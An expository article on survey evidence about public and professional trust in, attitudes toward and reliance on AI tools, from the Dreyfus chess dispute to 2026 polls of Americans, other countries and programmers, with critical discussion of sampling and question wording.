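# How public and professional attitudes toward AI tools changed from ridicule to reliance, and how trust in them forms

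## Attitude, trust and reliance: what the words mean and how they are measured

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are the views people hold about computer systems that do work that once required human thought, such as writing, translating or programming. Pollsters asked about these views long before most people had knowingly used such a system. Interest in the subject grew quickly after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language. Many people laughed at the early chatbots and their mistakes, and some of those people now use such tools every day.

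In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe. They found that use and awareness of AI had risen steadily, while feelings about it were mixed and expectations leaned somewhat toward concern. People use the tools more each year, yet many say they trust or like them little. This is only partly a puzzle, because people can regularly use something they think badly of, as a commuter may take the same unreliable train every morning.

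### Trust and reliance

In survey research, an attitude is a person's overall favourable or unfavourable view of AI. Approval is the judgement that AI is good for oneself or for society, and a person can judge the two differently. Acceptance is the willingness to have AI used for a given task. Trust is the expectation that an AI system will do what a person needs when they cannot be sure that it will. Reliance is acting on the system's output, regardless of how much a person says they trust it.

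Suppose an insurance company gives its clerks an AI tool that drafts letters. One clerk sends the drafts out almost unread because the daily quota leaves no time for checking. The clerk expects some of the letters to contain errors, is content for the tool to write letters but would object if it decided claims, and thinks AI will put colleagues out of work. The clerk relies heavily on the tool but trusts it little, and accepts it for one task without approving of AI. A pollster who interviewed the clerk could therefore accurately report scepticism even though a manager who counted the letters would accurately report heavy use.

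The separation of trust from reliance is older than chatbots and comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal under "uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter. Someone who can check every answer at no cost, or who loses nothing if the answer is wrong, has no need of trust. (Psychologists use "attitude" broadly enough to include an expectation of this kind, whereas pollsters usually mean general favour or disfavour.)

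Lee and See explain trust with a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. But an operator may trust an automatic controller and not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice, so a rise in use is weak evidence of a rise in trust.

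When Lee and See wrote, the most widely accepted definition of trust came from the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who in 1995 defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This definition makes trust an intention rather than an attitude. The difference affects questionnaires. "Do you think this system's answers are reliable?" and "Would you let this system plan your medication?" are both treated as questions about trust, but a cautious person may well answer yes to the first and no to the second.

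People also trust a system on different grounds, which Lee and See sort into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be more fragile than trust that rests on several. Ordinary chatbot users rely mostly on performance, because the chatbot's workings are obscure and they judge its purpose by what they think of the company behind it. A general survey question about "trust in AI" doesn't separate these grounds, so one respondent may be thinking of accuracy and another of whether technology companies can govern themselves. Dreksler and colleagues found only low to moderate trust in companies to do so.

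### Misuse, disuse and calibration

People can trust automation too much as well as too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They contrast this with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named these two failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. For an AI system that gives answers, over-reliance means accepting wrong output and under-reliance means rejecting correct output.

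Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm always catches it but also rings wrongly in one per cent of the healthy hours. Over a thousand hours the alarm rings about eleven times, and about ten of those are false. An operator who learns to ignore it is drawing a reasonable conclusion from experience rather than showing prejudice against machines, but will still miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to the effect on the people doing it. The insurance clerk's quota looks like an example, and such abuse can lead to misuse.

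A person's trust in a system should match the system's capability, a match that Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust exceeds the capability, and distrust falls short of it. They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and from specificity, which is whether the trust attaches to a particular function or moment or to the system as a whole. A person may trust a chatbot about the right amount on average and still not know which of its answers to doubt. Calibrated trust in the full sense is higher where the system is more reliable.

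For example, an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user who does not know which are right accepts 70 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All answers | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The user rejects 10 of the 80 right answers (12.5%), which is under-reliance, and accepts 15 of the 20 wrong ones (75%), which is over-reliance. The overall acceptance rate hides both errors. At 85%, it is close to the system's accuracy of 80%, which makes the user look well calibrated. Someone who rejected 15 answers at random would accept, on average, 68 right ones and 17 wrong ones, so the user's judgement improved on chance by only two answers in each group.

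The user made the correct choice 75 times, by accepting 70 right answers and rejecting 5 wrong ones. Accepting every answer would have given 80 correct choices. The user's caution avoided 5 wrong answers but lost 10 right ones, so it was worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true for a drug dose but not for a dinner recipe.

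Filling in such a table requires knowing which answers were right, and a questionnaire about trust does not provide that information. A general readiness to trust machines also does not predict misuse in any simple way. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to score people on complacency toward automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores detected 18.7%. This result is a reason for caution about inferring behaviour from an attitude scale, though one such result does not establish that trusting people are better monitors.

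### Dismissal before 2022

People ridiculed AI and its critics long before chatbots existed. The best-documented quarrel was about chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared that forecast with the results so far. He reported that a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before Simon's deadline.

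In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had arranged the game. Papert (1968) described the defeat with open relish in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, under the heading "Nor Can Dreyfus". A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

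Dreyfus was right about the wording, and "computers will never play chess" misquotes his sentence. But his 1965 paper also makes an argument about the future. Dreyfus argued that to evaluate a position, a program needs definitions of concepts such as danger to a piece. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a capture allows a forced mate, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A programmer must therefore either settle for a crude definition, which produces crude play, or refine it until the definitions become circular. Dreyfus held that human players avoid this problem because they can leave a situation partly ambiguous. He therefore listed chess among the activities open to digital computers "to only a small extent" and concluded that "the boundary is near".

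Papert objected that this treated a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Some computers played chess to some degree, and anyone making a serious claim about limits had to specify what degree, and on how large a machine. His memo is a hostile draft, but the objection is good and applies to much later argument about what AI "cannot do".

Even the statement of fact was doubtful. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, a program that MIT students began in 1959 could beat amateurs by 1962, though "amateur" covers a wide range of skill. In a 1972 book, Dreyfus claimed to be no more than a rank amateur and acknowledged his loss to Mac Hack VI, "a trifle gracelessly" in the opinion of a reviewer in The New York Review of Books. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes the moves as those of a beginner, so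 the famous game is poor evidence of the program's strength. Simon's forecast was also wrong, since a computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

By then fewer people regarded good chess as proof of intelligence. Writers on AI call this kind of shift the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine does it. They usually credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In his online CV, Tesler says that his actual words, in about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He aimed the remark at people who define humanity partly by an intelligence they take to be unique.

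Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, the paper that introduced an early conversation program, had described something similar with a different cause. Once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. In his account, it takes an explanation, and not just success, to lower the observer's opinion of the program. Weizenbaum hoped that his own readers would make the same reassessment. Lee and See hold that operators tend to trust automation whose workings they can understand. If both are right, an explanation can make a system both less impressive and more trusted.

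Neither Tesler nor Weizenbaum measured anything, and the AI effect could come from learning rather than wounded pride. People once assumed that anything able to play strong chess could do much else. Chess programs proved this wrong, which gave people a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. An observer cannot easily tell whether someone changed their mind for this reason or out of pride.

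### Samples, panels and other evidence

Polls about AI are also hard to compare across years because people's idea of intelligence changes. Dreksler and colleagues describe AI as a varied and shifting concept. A respondent in 2016 may have pictured a robot, while a respondent today may picture the chatbot on their phone. The same question can therefore draw different answers even if nobody has changed their mind. Dreksler and colleagues also drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and found that the vast majority concern what people think about AI, while far fewer concern what they feel or do.

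Who answers a poll matters as much as what the pollster asks. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the whole population, giving each person a known chance of selection. With 1,000 respondents, chance alone will usually move a percentage by no more than about three points in either direction. Some people refuse to take part, and pollsters correct for this by giving more weight to groups that answered too seldom. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, often people who have signed up on a website to take surveys for small payments. Pollsters can weight volunteers by age, sex and education too, but not by a trait they never measured, such as a liking for new technology. An online opt-in survey about AI may therefore include too many people who like new technology. A larger sample does not fix this, because the additional volunteers can share the same bias.

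Pollsters can track change over time with repeated cross-sections, which put the same question to new people each time, or with panels, which return to the same people. Suppose that 40% of adults say they trust AI in one year and 40% say so two years later. The cross-sections would show no change, but a panel might show that 15% of adults had moved from distrust to trust while another 15% had moved the other way. Panels lose members, however, and repeated questioning may make those who remain think about the subject more than other people do. Still, a series of cross-sections cannot confirm that individuals who once ridiculed AI came to use it, even if the overall figures rise steeply. Dreksler and colleagues count the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field.

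Surveys measure how many people give an answer, but not whether they act on it. Other kinds of evidence supply some of what surveys miss. Interviews and online posts give people's reasons in their own words, though these people are usually not a random sample. In an experiment, researchers who know the correct answers can count how often people wrongly accept or reject an answer, as in the example of the 100 answers, and can find out what causes these mistakes, though the task is often artificial. Usage records show what people did with a tool in ordinary life, but seldom show whether the reason was trust, habit or an employer's instruction.

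## Surveys of the public: more use, low trust, more concern

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked adults every year since 2021, in much the same words, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the answers for all six years. Pew has also asked about ChatGPT since 2023, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how many adults say they use it.

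| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. Only 18% of adults said in 2023 that they had tried ChatGPT, so most of the newly concerned were probably reacting to what they had heard about AI rather than their own experience of it. Over the next three years, another quarter of the population tried ChatGPT, and concern stayed between 50% and 52%. Enthusiasm halved over the whole period, but most of that fall also happened by 2023.

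Pew has changed the wording of both questions. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the 2021 question about concern began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", where Pew now says "artificial intelligence (AI)". This change could explain part of the jump if the older wording lasted through 2022, but not if Pew dropped it straight after the 2021 survey, because the jump came a year later.

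Until 2025 Pew asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?", but only of people who had heard at least a little about it. The 2026 question covered several chatbots and asked which ones people "ever use". Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped would count under the old wording but perhaps not under the new one, so the last change in the table is the least certain. The new wording doesn't affect the earlier rise from 18% to 34%. In February 2026, 49% of adults used some chatbot and 24% used one every day.

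A telephone poll found that opinion worsened in the past year, while Pew's figures did not change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. A second release with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives 53% for September, within the margin of error of the March figure.

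Much of this increase seems to have come from people who previously had no view. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. These are only net changes, but they may help to explain why Pew's figures stayed flat. Pew offers a middle answer, which a person who was undecided in 2025 and mildly pessimistic in 2026 could have chosen both times.

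Expectations about work worsened even more. In March 2026, 70% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56%. Only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21%.

### Trust in what AI produces

Trust did not rise with use in the Quinnipiac polls. In March 2026, 21% of adults thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as in April 2025. Two other American surveys asked similar questions of randomly recruited panels. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published the *AI Adoption Report* (2026). AP-NORC, the polling centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press, published *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

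| Survey | What it asked about | Most trusting answers | Middle | Least trusting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | Trust in information provided by AI | 5% "a lot" | 45% "some" | 50% "not much" or "none at all" |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | How often one can trust AI-generated information | 21% most or almost all of the time | 49% some of the time | 27% hardly ever |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | Confidence that information from AI, chatbots or search results is factual | 9% extremely or very confident | 42% all other answers | 49% not very or not at all confident |

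A journalist could use this table to report that 5%, 9%, 21% or 50% of Americans trust AI. NORC gets the 50% figure by adding "some trust" to "a lot". A person with moderate trust therefore counts as trusting in NORC's summary but as doubtful in a headline about Quinnipiac's 21%. In all three surveys, few people trust AI strongly and many place themselves in the middle.

AP-NORC also found that only 20% of adults think it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, though 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand. Someone may find a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule useful and still want to confirm the rule elsewhere.

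Low trust in information extends beyond AI. In the same AP-NORC survey, only 16% of respondents had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what the federal government says about health care, and 13% in what it says about elections and politics. Both figures had fallen by nine or ten points since 2024. Some of the doubt people express about chatbots may therefore be part of a wider distrust of information sources.

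Some people also use AI despite saying they plan to resist it. In Gallup's *AI*, 64% of American adults said they planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, but only 41% of the same sample never used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. So at least a fifth of adults must have been using generative AI while planning to resist AI. Some of them may have had little choice at work, and others may have had a different technology in mind when they answered.

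### What the wording changes

Roser compared five 2026 surveys of randomly selected respondents, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. He excluded opt-in polls because they can produce large errors. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked its randomly selected panel.

Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but by very different margins. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, and only 9% in each survey chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and 34% chose more good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in the Pew survey and about 1.6 to one in the Quinnipiac survey. Most of this difference probably comes from people with mixed feelings, who could choose the middle answer in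 Pew's survey but had to choose between harm and good in Quinnipiac's. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Pew also asks people to compare their concern with their excitement, whereas Quinnipiac asked about each separately. In Quinnipiac's survey, 80% of adults were at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. Of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But they were also much more likely to be excited (44% against 12%). Some of the fall in "more excited" answers in Pew's table may therefore come from people who are still excited but have become more worried than excited.

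Roser's title slightly overstates the case, because the answer sometimes depends on the question. Gallup found an even split when it asked adults to choose between two descriptions of AI. 49% chose the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use to improve their lives, and 49% chose something very different that threatened harm. A worried person could choose the first description without believing that people already use AI well. Gallup also ran the survey when less than a third of adults used generative AI every week.

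Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that opinion of AI had become more favourable within a month. In the first days of October 2026, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The survey also found that 56% used AI weekly, and that about a third of people with an unfavourable view of AI used it.

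This could be the start of a recovery, but the evidence is still thin. It is unclear whether Navigator drew its respondents at random, so its figures don't belong in the same series as Pew's. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could easily produce the four-point rise in favourable views, but would be less likely to produce the six-point fall in unfavourable ones. Among Republicans, favourable answers went from one point behind unfavourable ones to 15 points ahead. They had been 17 points ahead in December 2025, so an unusually low result in September could account for much of the improvement.

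The Ipsos survey in Roser's comparison took place from 9 to 13 October, just after Navigator's, and still found more people who thought AI was bad for society than good. Both findings could be right, because "favourable" is a vaguer word, and someone who likes their chatbot might use it while expecting AI to harm the country. Establishing a recovery would require repeating the same question in one of the random-sample surveys and getting more positive answers.

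### Age, sex and experience

Young adults use AI the most and, on several questions, are the most pessimistic about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 or over. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, versus 37% of people 50 or over. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of people born between 1997 and 2008 thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of those born before 1946.

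In the same poll, however, 35% of the youngest generation were very concerned about AI, slightly fewer than the 39% of baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964. About 26% of the youngest generation thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. Younger people thus trust AI's answers more but approve less of its effects on society. Many of them are looking for their first jobs, so AI's ability to do the work gives them good reason to fear it.

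In NORC's survey, people aged 30 to 44 trusted AI least. Only 42% of them had some or a lot of trust, compared with 55% of adults under 30. NORC suggests that this generation became sceptical after watching technology bubbles burst. But there was no such dip in Quinnipiac's survey, where people born between 1981 and 1996 were almost as trusting as the youngest generation, at 25%. NORC surveyed only about 1,100 people in total, so chance could account for much of the difference between age groups, and the dip may not be real.

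People who use AI more tend to view it more favourably. NORC found that 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. Two thirds of daily users but only 19% of never-users thought AI would make society better. In the Gallup survey, 71% of people who used generative AI daily saw AI as just another technological advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it.

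NORC concludes that trust and use reinforce each other, and Gallup suggests that acceptance may follow as use expands. A single survey can't establish either claim, because people who trusted AI from the beginning are more likely to have become daily users. Young adults fit neither claim well, since as a group they use AI heavily but have gloomy expectations.

If use creates trust, trust should have risen as more people used AI. NORC found that between April and November 2025 the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%, and the share of daily users rose from 14% to 21%. If people who took up AI soon came to trust it as much as existing users at the same level of use, a rough calculation suggests that the share with some or a lot of trust would have risen from about 43% to about 50%. NORC asked about trust only in November, so its data can't be used to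 check this estimate. Quinnipiac asked twice and found almost no change in trust. But non-use fell less in its samples, from 33% to 27%, and the margin of error could hide a gain in trust of three or four points. The polls don't rule out that experience builds trust, but they don't show that it has done so on a large scale.

Women are more sceptical than men. In NORC's survey, 46% of women and 54% of men had at least some trust in AI's information, and in Quinnipiac's poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. NORC connects the difference in trust to women's lower use of AI. British evidence suggests that use is only part of the reason. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 to place chatbots on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). Men rated chatbots about seven points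 higher than other respondents did, even after the analysis adjusted for regular use, age, education and political views.

Americans' trust in AI varies more by education and income than by sex. In NORC's survey, 61% of college graduates had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 41% of people with a high school education or less. Among people earning at least $100,000, 58% had that much trust, compared with 35% of those earning under $30,000. People with more money and education also use AI more, and many hold jobs in which a wrong answer does little harm or in which they know enough to spot it. The survey can't separate the effects of these factors on trust.

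### Parties, companies and government

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, though the gap varies by question, and the parties differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry at all. In the Pew survey that Roser cites, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans saw the risks as very serious, though YouGov's respondents are volunteers.

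Trust in the government to regulate AI also varies by party. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration more than specific AI rules.

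Pew found that in both years 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

Americans trust the leaders of AI companies less than they trust the information AI provides. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 24% said they had "a lot of" or "some" trust in these leaders, and 45% said they had none. When NORC asked about trust in the information, 50% chose one of the same two favourable answers. In Lee and See's terms, people seem to judge AI's performance more favourably than the purposes of those who build it.

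Few respondents can have been thinking of the people who run the leading AI laboratories. Navigator Research found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were better known and more unpopular. A question about "leaders of AI companies" therefore probably measures feelings about a few famous technology billionaires, or about large companies in general.

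Many people distrust AI companies and want the government to regulate AI, but they also doubt the government will do it well. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI.

### Healthcare and conditional acceptance

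Attitudes toward AI differ widely between tasks, and broad survey questions obscure this. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey that asked 3,488 adults whether AI should do each of eight healthcare tasks alone, do it with a person making the final review, or not do it at all. For translating between patient and doctor, 52% accepted AI with human review, 26% accepted it alone, and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI and 5% would let it decide alone. About half or more accepted AI for analysing and explaining scans and laboratory tests if a person reviewed the result.

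Most people therefore accept AI tools only under certain conditions, chiefly that the stakes are modest or that a person makes the final decision. The contrast between translation and insurance may also reflect what people think of insurers. Patients who expect insurers to look for reasons to refuse claims may object to any tool that speeds up refusals, however accurate it is.

When Yam and colleagues asked people about the use of AI for diagnosis and treatment in their own care, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with it and 30% said they would be comfortable. But only 36% expected AI to lead to worse health for patients, while 37% expected better health and 26% expected little difference. Some people would evidently be uncomfortable with AI even though they don't expect it to harm patients' health. About half thought AI would worsen the relationship between patient and doctor, and better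 health might not make up for that.

The even division has changed little since 2022, but different groups have again moved in opposite directions. The share expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45% among adults under 30, while the share expecting better health rose eight points to 42% among people aged 65 or over. Expectations differed even more by income, with 55% of upper-income adults and 25% of lower-income adults expecting better health.

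Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both the tool and a human, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the tool. In the poll's release, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill takes this as a sign of low trust in AI. That may be true of the 14%, but the 81% chose to involve the AI tool and could just as well want a second opinion, or someone who can explain the result and answer for a mistake.

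### Other countries

The British study by Enock and Margetts found far more trust than any of the American surveys. Between 63% and 71% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections, public services, climate change, law and health. They trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, but less than experts or online search. While 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits, 70% worried about the risks.

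These respondents had signed up to Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They matched the British population in age, gender and region, but 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC and 40% in a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. Enock and Margetts acknowledge that their sample is probably more digitally engaged than the public.

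About 68% of the sample used a chatbot every week, compared with only 35% of the public in the BBC survey. The sample's average position on the scale from harms to benefits was 56.7, slightly favourable. Regular users scored about 19 points higher than other people, after adjusting for age, gender, education and politics. If only 35% of the sample had been weekly users, its average would have been about six points lower, at roughly 50. That is the midpoint of the scale, so the apparent British optimism would disappear.

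According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous, and only 29% found them exciting. Across 32 countries, an average of 50% said they were nervous. The figures come from the annual Ipsos AI Monitor. The set of participating countries has varied, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the international average is a poor guide to change over time. It would rise if a country with below-average nervousness dropped out, even if nobody had become more nervous.

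*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the professional-services firm KPMG, is the largest recent comparison. The study surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In advanced economies 39% of people trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. Acceptance was higher, at 65% and 84% respectively. The table gives average scores for nine of the countries and the share of each sample with a university degree.

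| Country | Trust in AI (1–7) | Current safeguards adequate (1–7) | Perceived risks (1–5) | Graduates in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 78% |
| India | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 87% |
| China | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 76% |
| South Africa | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 46% |
| Hungary | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 31% |
| South Korea | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 73% |
| United Kingdom | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 50% |
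| United States | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 56% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 35% |

The last column gives reason to doubt the comparison. Graduates are a small minority of adults in India and Nigeria, but they make up most of these samples. Gillespie and colleagues report that, among the 17 emerging economies in the study, trust and use are highest in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Their samples also have the six largest shares of graduates in that group, all 74% or more. The Emirati sample was also 68% male. Online panels in such countries probably also include too many city dwellers, since people outside the cities are less likely to have a good internet connection.

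American figures give an idea of how much this could matter. In NORC's survey, graduates were 20 points more likely to trust AI than people with a high school education or less. If the same difference held in a country where one adult in five has a degree but four in five respondents do, the survey would overstate trust by about 12 points. The gap between emerging and advanced economies is 18 points, though many emerging economies had samples less skewed than the one in this example.

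Gillespie and colleagues checked for such an effect and found that the differences between the two groups of countries held after they controlled for age and education. This is good evidence that Indian graduates on online panels trust AI more than German graduates on such panels do. It is weaker evidence about India as a whole, because only about 13% of the Indian sample, or roughly 130 people, had no degree. Those people had all joined an online panel, which most of the hundreds of millions of Indians without degrees have not done, and statistical controls can't supply the views of people the survey didn't reach.

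Education can't be the whole explanation either. South Korea's sample reported much lower trust than China's despite having nearly as many graduates, and trust was much higher in South Africa's sample than in Britain's, which had more graduates. The division between "emerging" and "advanced" economies is also rather crude, since Hungary and Poland count as emerging but their trust scores of 4.1 and 3.8 fall within Western Europe's range.

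Respondents in some countries may tend to choose the high end of any scale, but this is probably not the main reason. If it were, Nigerians and Indians would also have reported higher risks than other people did. Their risk scores were about the same as the Americans' or lower.

Gillespie and colleagues' own explanation is mostly about institutions. In their statistical model, the strongest influence on trust was confidence in existing safeguards and in the organisations that develop and use AI, followed by expected benefits. The second column of the table follows the first closely, as this explanation would predict. But the same people gave all these answers in one questionnaire, and someone who likes AI may assume that the laws governing it are adequate. People who live under strict governments may also be reluctant to tell a stranger that the state has failed to protect them.

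Changes within countries are easier to interpret than differences between them, since a bias that stays the same largely cancels out. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between then and the end of 2024, the share of employees in those countries who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale, and average worry rose from 2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point one. In the United States, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 37% to 66%, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.2 to 3.9.

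Gillespie and colleagues think that people learned the limits of the new tools from experience, including their tendency to make things up. People may also have had a different technology in mind in 2022. Trust fell in high-trust countries too. Willingness to rely on AI fell from 5.4 to 5.2 in India and from 5.3 to 4.9 in China, even though people in China had become slightly less worried about it. In Brazil, the share of people who were worried rose from half to three quarters.

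## Surveys of professions: programmers, doctors, scientists and teachers

Most people who answer general polls about AI cannot easily check what a chatbot tells them, but professionals more often can, at least in their own field. Programmers can check especially easily, because they can run code and see whether it works. They also have the longest series of surveys. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed them every year since 2011 and has asked about AI since 2023.

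### Programmers

The figures below come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) and *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), and from its later survey results (Stack Overflow, 2025, 2026). "Trust" covers respondents who highly or somewhat trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output.

| Year | Responses | Use AI tools | Favourable | Trust accuracy | Distrust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 90,000 | 44% | 77% | 42% | – |
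| 2024 | over 65,000 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 30% |
| 2025 | 49,009 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | 30,903 | new question | 62% | new question | new question |

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) concluded that programmers were using AI more and trusting it less. A plausible reason is that code that nearly works can take an afternoon to fix, whereas programmers notice at once when code fails outright. In the 2025 survey, two thirds of programmers complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% complained that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

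Much of the fall in 2025 may nevertheless come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 60,907 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI tools, and about 46,000 of them did or planned to. Stack Overflow evidently asked only this group for an opinion of AI, since 45,873 people gave one. The 37,302 answers about trust roughly match the number of current users. In 2025, more than 33,000 people answered each of the three questions, so the figures include the 16% of respondents who neither used AI nor planned to.

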